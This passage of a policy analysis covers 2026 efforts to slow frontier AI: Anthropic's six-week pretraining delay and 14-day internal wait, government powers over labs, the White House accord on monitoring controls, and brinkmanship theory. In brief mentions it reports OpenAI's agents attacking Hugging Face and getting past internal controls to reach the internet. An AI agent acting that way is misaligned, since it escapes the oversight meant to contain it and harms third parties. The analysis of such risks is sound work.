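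The staff moves may matter most. Constantin reports that the people moving include several of the company's most senior leaders in capabilities research, and that dozens of others had already moved in recent months. If 100 people spend just the six weeks on safety, that is more than 11 years of work for one person. The moves also take experienced people away from making models more capable, which the delay to pretraining alone does not do.

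### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project modelled the pretraining delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

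The figure is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its staff can still test new training methods, prepare better data and improve the models they already have. When pretraining begins in January, it can use whatever they have learned. Anthropic mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers if it had arrived six weeks earlier.

Suppose the researchers have to use the older model for those six weeks, which makes them 6 per cent slower. They lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days. The 6 per cent is invented, but the example shows how a long delay to one step can cause only a short delay to the whole project.

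The estimate therefore depends on where progress comes from. The delay gains days if progress comes mostly from research between the big training runs, but it should gain more, up to the full six weeks, if progress comes mostly from the runs themselves.

The 14-day wait is shorter but has a larger effect, because it applies to each new frontier model and so slows the use of each model to help build the next. Lifland estimates that maintaining it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to consider, would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

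All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the wait covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Anthropic's wait covers models that advance the frontier, and the company decides which ones do. Even without meaning to cheat, it could probably avoid much of the delay by releasing improvements to its researchers in small steps.

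Rivals could also cancel out part of the delay, because the public cares about when the first dangerous system arrives, whichever company builds it. If OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic and doesn't wait, a four-week delay at Anthropic postpones that arrival by only two weeks.

Even very short delays have some value. If a year of safety research lowered the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, three days would lower it by 0.04 points and four weeks by 0.4. If catastrophe means extinction, even the 0.04-point reduction would prevent about 3 million expected deaths. But Amodei speaks of an extra year or two, and four weeks is less than a tenth of a year. Lifland thinks the world needs many years and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible.

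The measure could also have benefits beyond the modelled delay, since Anthropic says it will use the six weeks to make one particular model safer and harder to steal. If it succeeds, the measure could be worthwhile even if it doesn't delay dangerous capabilities at all. An assessor should therefore ask in January what Anthropic fixed. The company has already found and repaired more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but outsiders don't know how many were serious, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

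### What Anthropic told its investors

Five weeks before the announcement, Anthropic described its plans to potential investors in a prospectus. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not take other steps to pace itself alone, because it thought those steps would work only if the whole industry took them. He also found that Anthropic's core business plan was to "close the loop", meaning to automate AI research, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

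In the same document, Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, as reported in Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. It also told investors that it would fail commercially if it moved too slowly.

Anthropic adopted the November measures without waiting for anyone else, which goes somewhat beyond what Mowshowitz found in the prospectus and counts in its favour. But the measures are small enough to leave the business plan intact, because a company can still automate its research if it waits two weeks before using each new model to do so. Waiting three months would be a much harder choice, particularly for a company that has to pay for about $800 billion of computing power.

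The 14-day wait is therefore the most promising of the measures, but also the one Anthropic will have most reason to abandon. The more useful its models become for research, the more Anthropic loses with each day of waiting, so the pressure to drop the wait will be greatest when the danger is greatest. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said only weeks earlier that AI was already speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration.

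### OpenAI's postponed share sale

On the day he backed Amodei, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" to do so and said the company had work to do on safety, alignment, and cooperation between the industry and governments (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

Anyone can check this promise, since a company cannot sell shares to the public in secret. But it expires at the end of December, less than four months after he made it, and it does not limit what OpenAI trains or releases. OpenAI can also still raise money privately, as it did in November, when it raised $11 billion.

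The postponement could still make OpenAI safer indirectly. A chief executive who expects to sell shares within weeks has a strong reason to avoid bad news, such as a paused training run. Without a sale to protect, Altman can pause more easily. But he may have postponed the sale for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The pause in the summer followed the attack on Hugging Face, so a pause that OpenAI chose without an accident forcing it would be better evidence of restraint.

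### Whether one lab's restraint persuades others

Amodei presents the November measures as a demonstration that Anthropic believes in the rules it wants for everyone. On this view, what other people do in response matters more than the days gained.

The economic models give this some support, because a lab that publicly gives something up may change what its rivals expect it to do next. Legislators also gain a working example, since rivals can hardly call a waiting period impossible if the top-ranked company already has one. Lifland thinks the measures fall far short, but he likes the 14-day wait partly because it gives Anthropic practice.

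Anthropic's example will persuade rivals only if they can see that it is real and that Anthropic is giving something up. At present they have to take the company's word for most of this. A rival might also see the delay as a chance to get ahead, and in Gan's model the other labs sometimes speed up when one slows down a little.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more broadly that a leading lab draws its rivals into a race for capability as well as safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. He finds that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. The history of its pause pledge fits that description. If rivals copied the 2023 policy because Anthropic had shown that such a promise was possible, they may have learned from its decision to drop the pledge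 that they can drop theirs too.

Small steps could also take pressure off legislators, who may conclude that the companies are dealing with the problem. Amodei has tried to prevent this by asking for a law in the same essay, and legislators have little reason to find the modelled delays reassuring.

The best evidence that the example works would be OpenAI or Google adopting a waiting period that no government had demanded. Anthropic could make that more likely by publishing, before January, the conditions its security and alignment work must meet, and by letting its evaluators announce whether it has met them. Rivals would then know what they were being asked to match, and could see whether Anthropic kept waiting if it had not met the conditions.

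## Checking whether a government can steer the companies

A lab that slows down alone may only fall behind its competitors, but a government could in principle slow every lab on its territory at once. It would need the power to see what a lab is doing and the power to stop it. A government may also want the power to force a lab to continue research it would rather pause or to allow uses it has refused, and that power can endanger the public as easily as protect it. The US government tried to use all three powers in 2026, mostly without asking Congress for a new law.

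### What officials can see

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for AI developers to share advanced models with the government. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the order but said officials also need the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk" (CGTN, 2026).

At least one agency seems to do more than the order suggests. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime".

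If this is right, the government is better informed and more powerful than the public record implies. But the account names no models, so a "rejection" could mean anything from a cancelled release to a few extra safeguards. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of a model's dangerous abilities would help criminals. But secrecy also prevents voters, and probably most of Congress, from finding out what worried the officials or whether they approve models too easily.

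Officials who rely on voluntary sharing also learn only what a lab knows and chooses to tell them. OpenAI could not have warned anyone that its agents were about to attack Hugging Face, because its staff had not understood the early signs.

### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The main test of a government's power to make a lab continue was a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic sold Claude to the Pentagon but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates below come from Nolan and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion.

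| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Secretary of War Pete Hegseth tells the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei three days to accept such a term |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| Late February | Trump says he has told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 3 March | Hegseth designates Claude a "significant supply chain risk" |
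| 6 March | The Pentagon orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 3 June | Hegseth refuses to reconsider |
| 27 August | A federal court in California sets aside a separate designation under a narrower law |
| 25 September | The federal appeals court in Washington upholds the March designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

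The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Its officials pointed out that the company can change the model's safeguards and weights. They also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the company had raised concerns about its technology's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

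The California court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated the company's right to free speech. The judges in Washington applied a broader law, from 2018, and held that a supplier that can manipulate a product so that it refuses to work is a risk, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at sabotage and deception, and that openly refusing to permit certain uses was neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and being called a security threat.

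Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The designation remained in force in late November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Appeals could still last for years.

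The government wanted compliance rather than safety, as shown by what would have ended the dispute. Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing before the deadline, though signing would not have changed Claude. The court also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

The government had a respectable reason for its position. Soldiers need equipment that works when they use it, and voters elected the president, not Anthropic's founders, to direct the armed forces. However, one of the uses Anthropic refused was surveillance of those voters. A promise to stay within the law also protects people less where the law is out of date. For example, US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers, though they would have needed a warrant to demand similar records from a phone company. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have protected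 the public from surveillance by its own government.

The Pentagon could punish Anthropic but not make it agree. The company prospered anyway, although it warned investors that the dispute could still lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have given in.

The ruling may also conflict with safety goals. A lab that found a dangerous flaw in a deployed model would want to retrain or withdraw it, and a safety regulator would want the lab to be able to do so. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon can treat that ability as a security risk.

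### The export controls of June

The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that by mid-June, the administration had ordered Anthropic to suspend public access to its Mythos-class models over national security concerns. The administration used export controls, which under US law also cover giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country.

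The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after a suspension of more than two weeks. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) describes the review that came before the decision.

This is good evidence that the government can quickly stop a leading lab from selling a model, but the controls did not necessarily slow the lab's research.

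The government's aim in imposing the controls is much harder to judge than in the Pentagon dispute. According to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, the government never told Anthropic why it imposed them. Zafar notes that the controls followed the Pentagon's designation, but they came about three months later, and the order of events does not show that officials were punishing the company. Officials may have found a real danger. If so, other labs building similar models needed to hear about it, and they could not learn from a reason the government kept secret.

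### The White House accord

The administration's main public response to the summer's break-ins was the self-policing accord of 29 September, formally the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Huang signed for their companies, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that companies should have:

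1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else.

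Banks use a similar arrangement, but a government supervisor can also fine or close a bank. Under the accord, the reports go only to the company's own board. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous and the board released it anyway, the auditor would have nobody else to tell. Several of the practices were not new, either. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that top labs already had internal controls, and that OpenAI's had failed to keep its agents off the internet.

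Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented the accord as a success in itself, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The text gives some support to both views. The signatories committed to the measures whether or not Congress acts, but they also agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

Officials might have one indirect way to enforce the accord. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. But it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a commitment this general.

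The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also belongs to the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists its other named members as Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Michael wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon relied on against Anthropic. The group is meant to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, but Trump did not explain what it should do when those aims conflict.

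His own statements don't settle the matter. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to an earlier report by the news agency. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

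These positions are compatible if Trump wants to deal with particular dangers privately and avoid general rules, which is roughly what his administration has done. But a lab cannot plan around that policy, because it does not know what officials will object to. A company that expects officials to favour it next month may also prefer to wait rather than change anything.

### A request to stop cryptography research

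The clearest case of the government slowing several labs at once concerns *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials that their models were improving much faster than expected at the mathematics behind code-breaking. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken the internet's encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

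The NSA asked the companies to pause. All three did, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They did not mention a pause, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing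 legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

If the Reuters account is right, a request slowed three rival labs within a few months, without a law or a court order. The economic models may explain why this could work. The NSA asked the leading American competitors to stop the same work, so none had to fear falling behind the others. The pause also cost the labs little revenue, because they earn their money from other work. Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" and said the government was right to take charge of the decisions. He might answer differently if officials asked OpenAI to stop improving its models in general.

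This looks much more like an attempt to prevent harm than the Pentagon dispute did. But the NSA has an interest of its own, because it exploits weaknesses like these to spy on foreign governments. In 2017 criminals disrupted hospitals across England using a Windows flaw that the NSA had known about for years and kept secret for its own use. This time the agency publicly urged organisations to move to safer cryptography. It did so on 2 December, sooner than even the companies expected.

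The NSA is now considering more permanent rules. AI researchers might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The labs employ many foreigners, and the government could classify some cryptographers' own research and forbid them to read it. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export and use of strong encryption and eventually failed.

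The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the new effort to fail too, because foreign companies will do the work that Americans cannot. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that gap applied to code-breaking and Chinese researchers kept going, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead. That is a reason to keep such pauses short, or to use them to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

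### What the state needs from the labs

A government that relies on the labs will find it harder to stop them. The armed forces already rely on them. The Pentagon considered Claude a serious enough risk to ban, yet gave its staff up to six months to remove it. Civilian agencies are adopting AI too. Basu recounted that on the day of the accord, Trump launched America.gov, a website that uses AI to guide people to federal services.

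The state also depends on the labs for knowledge. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them, but even the NSA learned of the weaknesses in cryptography from the companies. Officials who need a lab's help to understand a danger cannot easily challenge what the lab tells them about it. The labs also pay far more than the government does, so officials who learn to judge a model may soon get a job offer from the company that built it.

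Economic growth may be the strongest tie between the government and the companies. Anthropic alone has promised to buy computing power that costs as much as 2.7 per cent of annual US output, although it will spread the spending over more than a year. Much of that money pays for data centres, power stations and the people who build them. An order to slow down would put some of this spending at risk and would probably lower share prices, which affect the pensions of millions of voters. The loss would appear within days, but if the order prevented a disaster, nobody might ever know.

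This gives officials some of the same incentives as shareholders. A president who faces an election in a year gains from rapid investment now and may have left office before the danger arrives.

The labs also need the state, which controls exports and can help protect their models from foreign spies. This dependence may partly explain why they agreed so readily to the NSA's request. But the government has used this leverage most openly to win better terms for itself as a customer.

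### Taking the labs over

Nolan lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. The threat of nationalisation could give officials influence without a new law. A chief executive who believes that defying officials could lead to the founders losing their company has a reason to agree to a smaller request.

The threat is weaker than it sounds, for legal and practical reasons. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he needed authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to pay for what it takes. At their latest valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost $2.75 trillion, nearly two-fifths of a year's federal spending, and Google would still be competing. Staff could also quit, as most of OpenAI's threatened to do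 in 2023.

A threat of this kind could also make the public less safe. The companies promptly told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses, but the next lab to make a dangerous discovery might disclose less if it expected to lose control of its business.

Public ownership has more to recommend it as a remedy. A single owner of the American labs could end the race between them, which causes much of the danger in Gan's model. It could delay an AI model without worrying about next quarter's revenue, and it could pay for far more damage than any company could. Voters could at least remove the officials in charge.

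But ending the commercial race does not guarantee restraint. The Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals, and many of its scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having one. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. A government that saw itself in a race with China could drive a nationalised lab as hard as a private owner would.

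A state owner would also have to regulate itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress split it up partly because the two jobs conflicted. Victims might not be better off either, since they can sue the federal government only where it has agreed to be sued.

The Pentagon dispute provides the strongest objection to nationalisation. The administration demanded a model without Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and under public ownership it would not have needed the company's agreement. Nationalisation therefore makes most sense for someone who worries much more about losing control of AI than about a government abusing it, and who trusts future governments as well as the present one. Independent inspectors with the power to halt a training run would provide some of the same protection against losing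 control without giving officials the model, though this would still require a law.

### How China controls its own labs

The US government's difficulties are not universal. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The rules, in force since August 2023, require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". Chinese law also obliges organisations to assist the intelligence services when asked, so officials can legally demand information that American agencies mostly get by agreement.

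Chinese authorities have shown that they can stop a powerful technology company. In November 2020 they halted the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, a record at the time. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the country's financial regulators. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The stake came with the right to appoint a director, which gave the state a say in the business without having to buy it.

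Chinese officials also influence which technology the labs use. In 2025 they discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's chips, so that demand would go to domestic suppliers. This probably slowed some AI development. A government that believed it was in an all-out race for superintelligence would have had strong reason to let its labs buy every good chip they could get.

However, a government can control companies without controlling catastrophic risk. The 2023 rules cover services for the public but exempt research that a company keeps to itself, where a loss of control might begin. Ant's case looks rather like Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since both companies publicly defied officials and suffered for it, although regulators also had real worries about Ant's lending. No regulator can recall a model once people around the world have downloaded it, as they have with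 DeepSeek's.

The Chinese state needs its companies as well. Officials softened their approach to technology firms after the state's campaign against them had wiped out more than $1 trillion of their market value and economic growth had slowed. In February 2025 President Xi Jinping invited leading entrepreneurs to a televised meeting, which Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended.

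## Judging whether company risk-taking helps a state bargain

A government that struggles to restrain its AI labs might still hope to gain from the danger they create. If American companies take risks that frighten Beijing, perhaps Beijing would make concessions to get them to stop. States have used shared danger as leverage before, most famously with nuclear weapons, and economists and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when this can succeed. Officials can use that work to check the claim that fast-moving labs strengthen America's bargaining position.

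### Threats that leave something to chance

During the Cold War, the United States wanted to deter the Soviet Union from seizing West Berlin. A deliberate nuclear war over Berlin would have destroyed America too, so Soviet leaders had good reason to doubt that any president would start one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that a state nobody expects to start a war on purpose can still threaten its opponent by taking steps that make an accidental war more likely. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and it works because the threatener does not fully control the final decision.

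In one of his examples, two people are in a rowing boat. If one says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other won't believe it. But if the first starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. This works only if the danger is real, and both people share it.

His purest example is a black box containing a roulette wheel. Each day the wheel spins, with a small known chance of setting off total war. The box runs until the Russians meet a demand, and its owner can't stop it sooner, so war could begin without the owner ever deciding to start one.

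The risk has to be small, because it begins before the other side has time to comply. At 1 per cent a week, the box carries a total risk of about 4 per cent over a month and 41 per cent over a year (1 − 0.99^52 ≈ 0.41). It could put pressure on a rival to withdraw some troops, but it would be far too dangerous for negotiating a treaty that takes a year to write.

Schelling thought real crises worked in a similar way, though they have no such box. When tension rises, armies go on alert, commanders have less time to think, and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. He compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper as people walk down it, where nobody knows exactly when they will slip. Each side can see the danger growing and can reduce it by backing away. He called this contest competition in risk-taking.

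### How much danger a state should accept

Suppose a state is in a dispute with a rival. Conceding is worth 0 to the state, winning is worth 20 and a disaster is worth −100. If the state stands firm, there is a chance *p* of disaster. If they avoid disaster, the rival yields half the time, and the other half the state ends up conceding anyway. Standing firm is then worth

(1 − p) × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0) − 100p = 10 − 110p

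The state should stand firm as long as this is more than 0, which is true when *p* is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. This threshold is its *critical risk*, the highest chance of disaster at which it still prefers standing firm to conceding.

| Change to the example | Critical risk |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| Winning is worth 30 instead of 20 | 13.0% |
| The rival yields 80 per cent of the time | 13.8% |
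| The rival is certain to yield | 16.7% |
| A disaster costs 200 instead of 100 | 4.8% |

In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) defines a state's *resolve* as the highest risk it would run to prevail. He assumes that running the risk would bring victory, so the state's resolve in the example is the 16.7 per cent in the fourth row. The critical risk is lower when the state may run the risk and still lose.

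If both sides know which of them has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the less resolved side gives way before anyone takes a risk. It knows the other would always go further. Crises happen when each side thinks it may have more resolve. Each then raises the danger a little at a time, usually with great reluctance, until one backs down or they lose control of events.

But *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) found that when neither side is sure of the other's resolve, the more determined state may lose, and more resolve can even lower its chance of winning. In Powell's 2003 analysis, a missile shield makes the United States press its disputes harder, so unless the shield is extremely good, it probably raises the chance that a nuclear weapon hits the country. A government that thought its labs had mostly solved AI safety might become bolder in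 the same way.

### When a company raises the danger

Now suppose the danger comes from companies. Labs on the state's territory speed up, and the chance of disaster rises to 15 per cent. Standing firm is now worth 10 − 16.5, or −6.5. Conceding is still worth 0, so the state would rather concede.

But conceding does not stop the companies, because they are not racing over the dispute and will carry on after it ends. If the 15 per cent risk remains, conceding is worth −15, because the state gives up the prize and still faces the danger. Standing firm is worth −6.5, so it is again the better choice. The state keeps arguing over the prize much as it would have without the labs, but everyone is in more danger.

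The rival faces the same problem, because a danger puts pressure on a state only to the extent that giving in would reduce it. The rival might gladly give something up to end a 15 per cent risk of disaster, but not if the risk would stay the same.

### What turns a danger into leverage

Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, explains what a threat needs besides the power to hurt. The other side must know what the threatener wants, and must believe that it can avoid the harm by complying. Certain death may stun people, he writes, but it gives them no choice. For danger that companies create, this leads to four conditions:

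1. The rival sees the risk and believes it.
2. Somebody attaches a demand to it.
3. Meeting the demand lowers the risk.
4. The state can deliver that reduction, and the rival expects it to.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 met all of them. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States demanded their removal. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, leading American officials believed war could come without either side deciding on it, and they used that risk deliberately. Removing the missiles would end the confrontation, and President Kennedy could call off an invasion of Cuba, although his military chiefs were pressing him to attack.

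*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of a book on why threats fail, argues that Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba did more to resolve the Cuban missile crisis than the test of nerve Americans long remembered. Soviet records suggest that Nikita Khrushchev was ready to accept that promise even without the secret American offer to remove missiles from Turkey. The book acknowledges that this is a minority view among scholars. If it is right, the most famous success of brinkmanship depended heavily on reassurance.

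The same work uses the 2017 WannaCry attack to show what happens without reassurance. The attack locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The harm was real and the demand was clear, but victims had little reason to think that paying would get their files back. A week later, only about 300 had paid.

Suppose American labs create a 15 per cent risk of a disaster in which China would lose 100. Washington wants a concession that would set China back 5, and it would not give way first. If China refuses, its expected loss is 15. If it yields and the risk stays the same, its expected loss is 19.25 (0.85 × 5 + 15), so it should yield only if it is confident enough in the promise that the risk will fall.

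| What Washington promises | China's expected loss if Washington delivers | How sure China must be before it yields |
|---|---|---|
| The danger ends | 5 | 30% |
| The danger falls from 15% to 5% | 9.75 | 45% |
| The danger falls from 15% to 10% | 14.5 | 89% |
| The danger falls from 15% to 12% | 16.4 | It should refuse even if certain |

If three labs each contributed a third of the danger, the third row would describe a government that could stop one of them. China would have to be almost certain that the promise would be kept before making even this small concession, although the danger is large.

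### Testing the labs against the conditions

Chinese officials can see part of the risk. American lab leaders have described it in public, and the break-ins of 2026 were widely reported. But the most capable models are inside the companies, and officials in Washington keep secret much of what they know about them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Chinese leaders may also doubt the evidence they do see. If American technology leaders disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, Chinese leaders may well side with those who think it isn't, and then the danger would give them no reason to concede.

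American AI labs create danger without attaching a demand to it. OpenAI and Anthropic train models to sell them and to stay ahead of each other, and neither company offers to stop if China does something. Washington's stated aim is to win, which China can't satisfy with any particular concession. A diplomat could add a demand later, but meeting it would have to reduce the danger from American labs.

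It is hard to think of a Chinese concession that would make the race much safer by itself. China could offer to slow its own developers, which might ease some of the pressure on American companies. But if every Chinese lab stopped, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other. Three labs are enough for a dangerous race in Gan's model, which contains no foreign rival. A Chinese concession would therefore remove much of the danger only if Washington responded by slowing all the American labs.

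Washington has some power to restrain AI companies, as the June export controls and the NSA's request on cryptography showed. But no US law limits the pace of development, and companies may stop honoring an informal request when a new model is developed or a new president takes office. Chinese negotiators would reasonably ask what would happen if a company refused, and American officials currently have no good answer.

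*The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* gives three reasons why targets doubt such promises. One is that others, such as allies or domestic factions with their own demands, may carry out the punishment whatever the negotiator wants. Labs have no demands on China, but they pose the same problem because they could cause the disaster even after China had complied.

A second reason is that the threatener may have several quarrels with the target and use the same punishment for all of them. In the 1970s and 1980s South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because its leaders expected sanctions to continue until they also gave up apartheid. Beijing could similarly suspect that an agreement on AI would bring no relief from restrictions on chips or trade.

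Targets also fear that giving in will invite further demands. In 1941 the United States restricted oil sales to Japan. When Japanese diplomats offered concessions that autumn, Roosevelt added new conditions. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and chose war. An AI agreement with inspections could raise a related fear, since China would have to reveal projects that Washington might not know about and might then want to stop.

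### The best case for leverage

The case for leverage is that other countries can take the danger seriously when a government can't fully restrain its labs, just as they could with Schelling's passenger once the boat is rocking. Nobody would believe a president who threatened to release an uncontrollable AI system, but many people believe that companies in a close race could release one by mistake.

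A state can bargain with a danger that nobody created for that purpose. Schelling noted that a threat of this kind can exist whether or not a state realises it, as a by-product of things the state has strong reasons to do anyway. American labs create the risk by pursuing profit and scientific prestige. A diplomat could truthfully say that Washington did not design the danger and would like help ending it.

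This seems to require a government that cannot stop the labs now but could limit them once China agrees, which can happen if an agreement would change what is politically possible at home. The most common argument in Washington against slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. A binding Chinese commitment would remove that objection and could persuade Congress to pass a limit that would otherwise fail. Congress could even pass the limit in advance, to take effect when China adopts an equivalent, so that China would know exactly what it had to do and what it would get in return.

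A technical lead would also give the United States something to trade. A country in front gives up more by slowing down, so its offer to slow down is worth more. The United States could also offer to share some of the benefits, such as access to medical discoveries or to some of the chips it now restricts. In Tan's model, players stop deploying AI at an expected loss once the winner has to share enough of the prize, because coming second is no longer a disaster.

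A lead may also add to a state's military power, which the simple example omits. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) observes that standard accounts of brinkmanship give military strength almost no role, though leaders in some crises had to choose between using more power and running less risk. A faster American lab might bring the United States better weapons or cyber defences as well as more danger, and China might make concessions because of that added power.

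This is probably the strongest part of the case, but it is an argument for being ahead, and a country can be ahead without its companies taking more risk. If American labs could keep the same lead at half the speed because everyone else had slowed down too, the United States would have just as much to bargain with.

If the labs raised the risk in the last example from 15 to 25 per cent, China would need to be only 16 per cent sure that yielding would end the danger, instead of 30 per cent. That is a real gain in bargaining power, but the extra 10 percentage points of risk would mean 800 million more expected deaths if the disaster is extinction. Washington could get a similar result by passing a law that made China twice as confident in Washington's promise, without adding to the danger if the talks failed.

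An AI agreement could also take too long to negotiate. The most dangerous phase of the Cuban crisis lasted 13 days, and Soviet crews could pack up missiles quickly, whereas an AI agreement would need definitions, inspectors and probably legislation in two countries. A danger large enough to force a decision within weeks could easily cause the disaster before the negotiators had finished. Officials would feel little pressure to act on a danger they could tolerate for years.

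### How Beijing might read a company's move

In a nuclear crisis, a state learns about its rival's resolve from what the rival's government does. A new training run at OpenAI is much better evidence about OpenAI's investors and competitors than about how much danger the White House would accept. A Chinese analyst who treats it as a signal from Washington could badly misjudge American resolve, and in Powell's account, crises arise from uncertainty about resolve.

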